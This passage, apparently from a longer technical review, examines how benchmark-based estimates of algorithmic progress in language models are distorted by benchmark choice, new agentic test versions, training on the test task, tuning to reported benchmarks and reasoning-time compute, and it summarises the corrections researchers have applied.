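Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. On a benchmark with an $\alpha_b$ of 2, a score of 73% means the model's capability is half a unit above the difficulty, which is nearly a year of progress at the frontier.

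The team fitted all these numbers together to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit can compare two models that share no benchmark, as long as other models link their benchmarks. Since the scale is arbitrary, the team set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. They excluded models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. The fit uses no dates or compute figures, so it involves no assumption about how fast models improve.

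The choice of benchmarks still matters. The team dropped a random share of the benchmarks 100 times and refitted the model each time. The median yearly gain was 0.54 units, close to the 0.55 from the full set, with a 95% interval of 0.43 to 0.64. With the compute slope from the Llama families and compute growing 4.1-fold a year, the ends of that interval correspond to 3-fold and 11-fold algorithmic progress a year. The true spread could be larger or smaller, because the slope would also change with the benchmarks.

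A single capability score also hides differences in what developers train their models to do. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a picture was taken. Claude models would score higher on an index with more coding tests. The weight each benchmark gets is also partly arbitrary, since splitting one into two similar halves would count it twice without adding any questions.

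### Newer tests and new versions

Models saturate benchmarks within a few years or even months, so the makers of an index have to keep adding harder ones. Many of the new tests are agentic, meaning the model has to complete a task in many steps using tools such as a command line. Developers have trained models heavily for such work only in the last few years, so an older model can fail an agentic test because it wasn't trained to use the tools, even if its training recipe was efficient. Replacing old tests with agentic ones then widens the measured gap between old and new models, and the increase looks like algorithmic progress.

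The AAII shows how large this effect could be. The switch to version 4.0 widened the gap between the same top models and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp from 7 points to as much as 17. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp lost half its points, while the top models lost about a third. An uneven drop like this can change the estimated rate of progress. If every model's score had shrunk by the same factor, the compute slope and the yearly gain would have shrunk together and the rate would have stayed the same.

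Mixing benchmark versions causes the opposite error. If an analyst used the old scores for older models and the new ones for later models, measured capability would fall sharply at the changeover, and the analyst could conclude that methods had got worse. A consistent series needs every model rescored on the same version, which often isn't done because developers withdraw old models or nobody pays to rerun the tests.

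The ECI is less exposed to this problem, since an older model can be scored on the older tests it took. But the scale depends on the models that took both old and new tests. If most of those models do badly on a new agentic benchmark, the fit assigns it a very high difficulty, and the ECI may then overstate the general capability gained by later models trained for agentic tasks. Ho and colleagues think the framework already somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them.

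### Training on the test task

Contamination, the presence of test questions or very similar material in the training data, raises scores directly. It tends to grow over time because a published benchmark spreads across the web and later models train on more recent copies of the web. Developers can also raise scores without any leaked questions by training on material of the same kind as the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task and regard it as acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

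The study compared 56 base models (pre-trained but not instruction-trained) with 70 million to 70 billion parameters ($N$). It included only models with a known number of training tokens ($D$), so that pre-training compute could be calculated as $6ND$. It then split the models into those from before and after November 2023. Around that time, developers began to describe practices such as including instruction data in pre-training or choosing the mix of training data by its effect on benchmarks.

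Their regression estimates how much better the newer models score at the same compute:

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r.$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is pre-training compute, $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing, and $c_e$ is the log compute at which models start to beat guessing. $N$ is 1 for the newer models and 0 for the older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' lead. They estimated $\theta$ for MMLU and for GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems.

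To correct for unequal preparation, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave every model the same extra training before testing it. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics examples. This took very little compute compared with pre-training. The newer models' lead almost disappeared, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

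| Comparison | Test | Lead before equal training (points) | Lead after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones | MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Newer models over older ones | GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Older models with task training over the same models without it | MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Older models with task training over the same models without it | GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |

The last two rows test the method itself. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used only older models and trained copies of them on the task data. The trained copies had a lead similar to that of the newer models. Training both groups on the task data removed this lead.

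They also looked for signs that the newer models had memorized test questions. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had almost no lead under the usual scoring, which uses the probability the model assigns to each answer. When they put the same questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format, newer models led by about 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. On MMLU, removing the multiple-choice format shrank the lead to less than a point. The newer models therefore seem to have become better at multiple choice, with little sign that they know more or have memorized the questions.

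If MMLU accuracy rose by 15 points with each tenfold increase in compute, a 7.3-point lead would be equivalent to using about 3 times as much compute, and a 0.5-point lead to using only about 8% more. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured progress as the area by which newer models extend the best accuracy reached at each level of compute. After equal training, this area was 6 times smaller on MMLU and about 5 times smaller on GSM8K.

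The correction may remove too much. Better training data can teach a model to reason about mathematics as well as to answer in the expected format, and hundreds of thousands of extra examples could erase both advantages. Equal scores at equal compute can also hide some progress. Newer models tend to be small for the amount of text they train on, which is a poor use of compute under the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues. Llama 3 8B nevertheless matches Llama 2 70B with similar training compute, and it takes much less compute to run.

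For catch-up progress, the uncorrected score may be the right one, because a developer who only needs a model to pass a particular test can train for it, which reduces the compute needed. But estimating how quickly the compute needed for general capability falls requires the corrected score.

### Later evidence on equal preparation

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, training each model separately on each benchmark before testing it. They measured how well the benchmarks agree on model rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. After this equal preparation, average tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and a single number per model explained 86% of the variation in scores. This supports the ECI's assumption that one number can describe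 capability, but only for models with equal preparation.

The same experiments support the older perplexity estimates. Perplexity predicted task performance poorly across model families until the models were equally prepared for the benchmarks, after which rankings by perplexity and by task score agreed well. Even a base model's perplexity before the extra training predicted its task scores afterwards. Perplexity may therefore track the progress that remains once benchmark preparation is equal, although Zhang and colleagues tested no model above 14 billion parameters.

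Recent models can still score differently after the same instruction training. *No Second Run* (2026) trains several models on the same 6.33 billion tokens of instruction data, without reinforcement learning, to isolate the quality of their pre-training. Its own model, 801-30B-A3B, averages 81.3 across 13 benchmarks, second to Qwen3.5-35B-A3B at 83.8. This ranking is in line with that of the base models before the training. This agreement suggests that base-model scores now reflect more than familiarity with the test, though a stable order is weaker evidence than a stable gap in points.

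Developers also check directly for leaked questions, and they now do this for agentic training data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including three versions of Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a command line. It looks for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. Such a check can find copied problems, but training on the same kind of work would still raise Terminal-Bench scores.

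Ho and colleagues looked for tuning to benchmarks in the data behind their 2025 index by comparing each model's capability on benchmarks that leading developers had reported at least once with its capability on the others. Using only benchmarks from 2024 onwards, they found that models were 0.12 units more capable on the reported ones, equivalent to about two and a half months of frontier progress. The difference was not statistically significant.

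This is only mildly reassuring, because reporting a score is a crude sign of tuning and the test measured the average gap, not its growth. If the gap had grown by 0.12 units every year, the 6-fold estimate would be twice as high as it should be. Rohin Shah, a co-author of that paper, still expects tuning to inflate MIRI's catch-up rate, though he thinks contamination is probably a small factor.

### Reasoning models and inference compute

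A reasoning model can raise its score by writing out a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, which uses inference compute that the training compute figure doesn't include. When an index scores such a model at its highest effort, the whole gain looks like more efficient training. Ho and colleagues keep the best result when a model has several for the same benchmark, and their list of notable models includes the high-effort versions of GPT-5 and o3.

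According to a reader of Scher's analysis, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 50 on the AAII with reasoning and 41 without. Both scores come from the same training run. At 10 points per order of magnitude of training compute, the 9-point difference would look like an 8-fold reduction in the compute needed.

If scores rise by $m$ points for each OOM of inference compute, and developers use $w$ OOM more of it each year, the estimated rate of progress in training rises by $mw/k$. If $m$ is 4, $w$ is 0.5 and the compute slope $k$ is 10, the estimate is 0.2 OOM a year too high, the same error that the 2-point drift above causes.

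Scher accepts that later models are more likely to have reasoning training, but questions why this should count against his estimate. Someone studying 2008 to 2015 could equally object that later models were more likely to use a new architecture, which Scher would call algorithmic progress. Shah replies that catch-up progress is meant to measure the cost of getting a certain benefit. Training compute used to be a good proxy for that cost, but for reasoning models it no longer is.

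Both are right, but about different quantities. Reasoning training is an improvement in method, and a government that wants to know how small a training run could produce a dangerous model should count it in full. Shah's objection is stronger for anyone who wants to know how quickly a capability becomes cheap to use, or who multiplies the rate by growth in compute. Multiplying them would count a developer's spending on longer reasoning as better training methods.

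Analysts could correct for this by comparing models at the same inference budget, or by adding running cost to the regression. When Gundlach and colleagues added running cost for GPQA-Diamond, the yearly improvement fell by about half. If the same happened in a regression on training compute and the compute slope stayed the same, an estimate of 20-fold a year, like the one from the 2025 paper's ordinary regression, would fall to its square root, about 4.5-fold.

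### What the corrections have been applied to

| Source of error | Correction or check | What the researchers applied it to |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary size | extra term in the regression | the halving time, which moved from 8.4 to 8.0 months |
| Longer contexts | rough estimate of the yearly effect | yearly loss reductions, without a new fit |
| Wikipedia in training data, sub-word tokens, preprocessing, stride | none, only an argument that they are too small to matter | nothing |
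| Choice of benchmarks | random subsets | the yearly gain in capability |
| Tuning to reported benchmarks | comparison with unreported ones | average capability |
| Training on the test task | equal training before testing | scores at fixed compute |
| Longer reasoning | running cost held fixed | the yearly gain on GPQA-Diamond |

Only the correction for vocabulary size has been used to estimate a new halving time, and it made the least difference. The correction for training on the test task has the largest measured effect. Estimating a halving time with it would require compute figures, which are already available for the 56 models, and each model's release date, because the published regression only separates two periods.

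The same correction would be harder to apply to the recent estimates based on the AAII and the ECI. Equal training requires access to a model's parameters, which the developers of most frontier models do not release. It also requires training examples for each test. Zhang and colleagues considered only benchmarks with at least 1,000, and many of the newest and hardest tests are too small to qualify.
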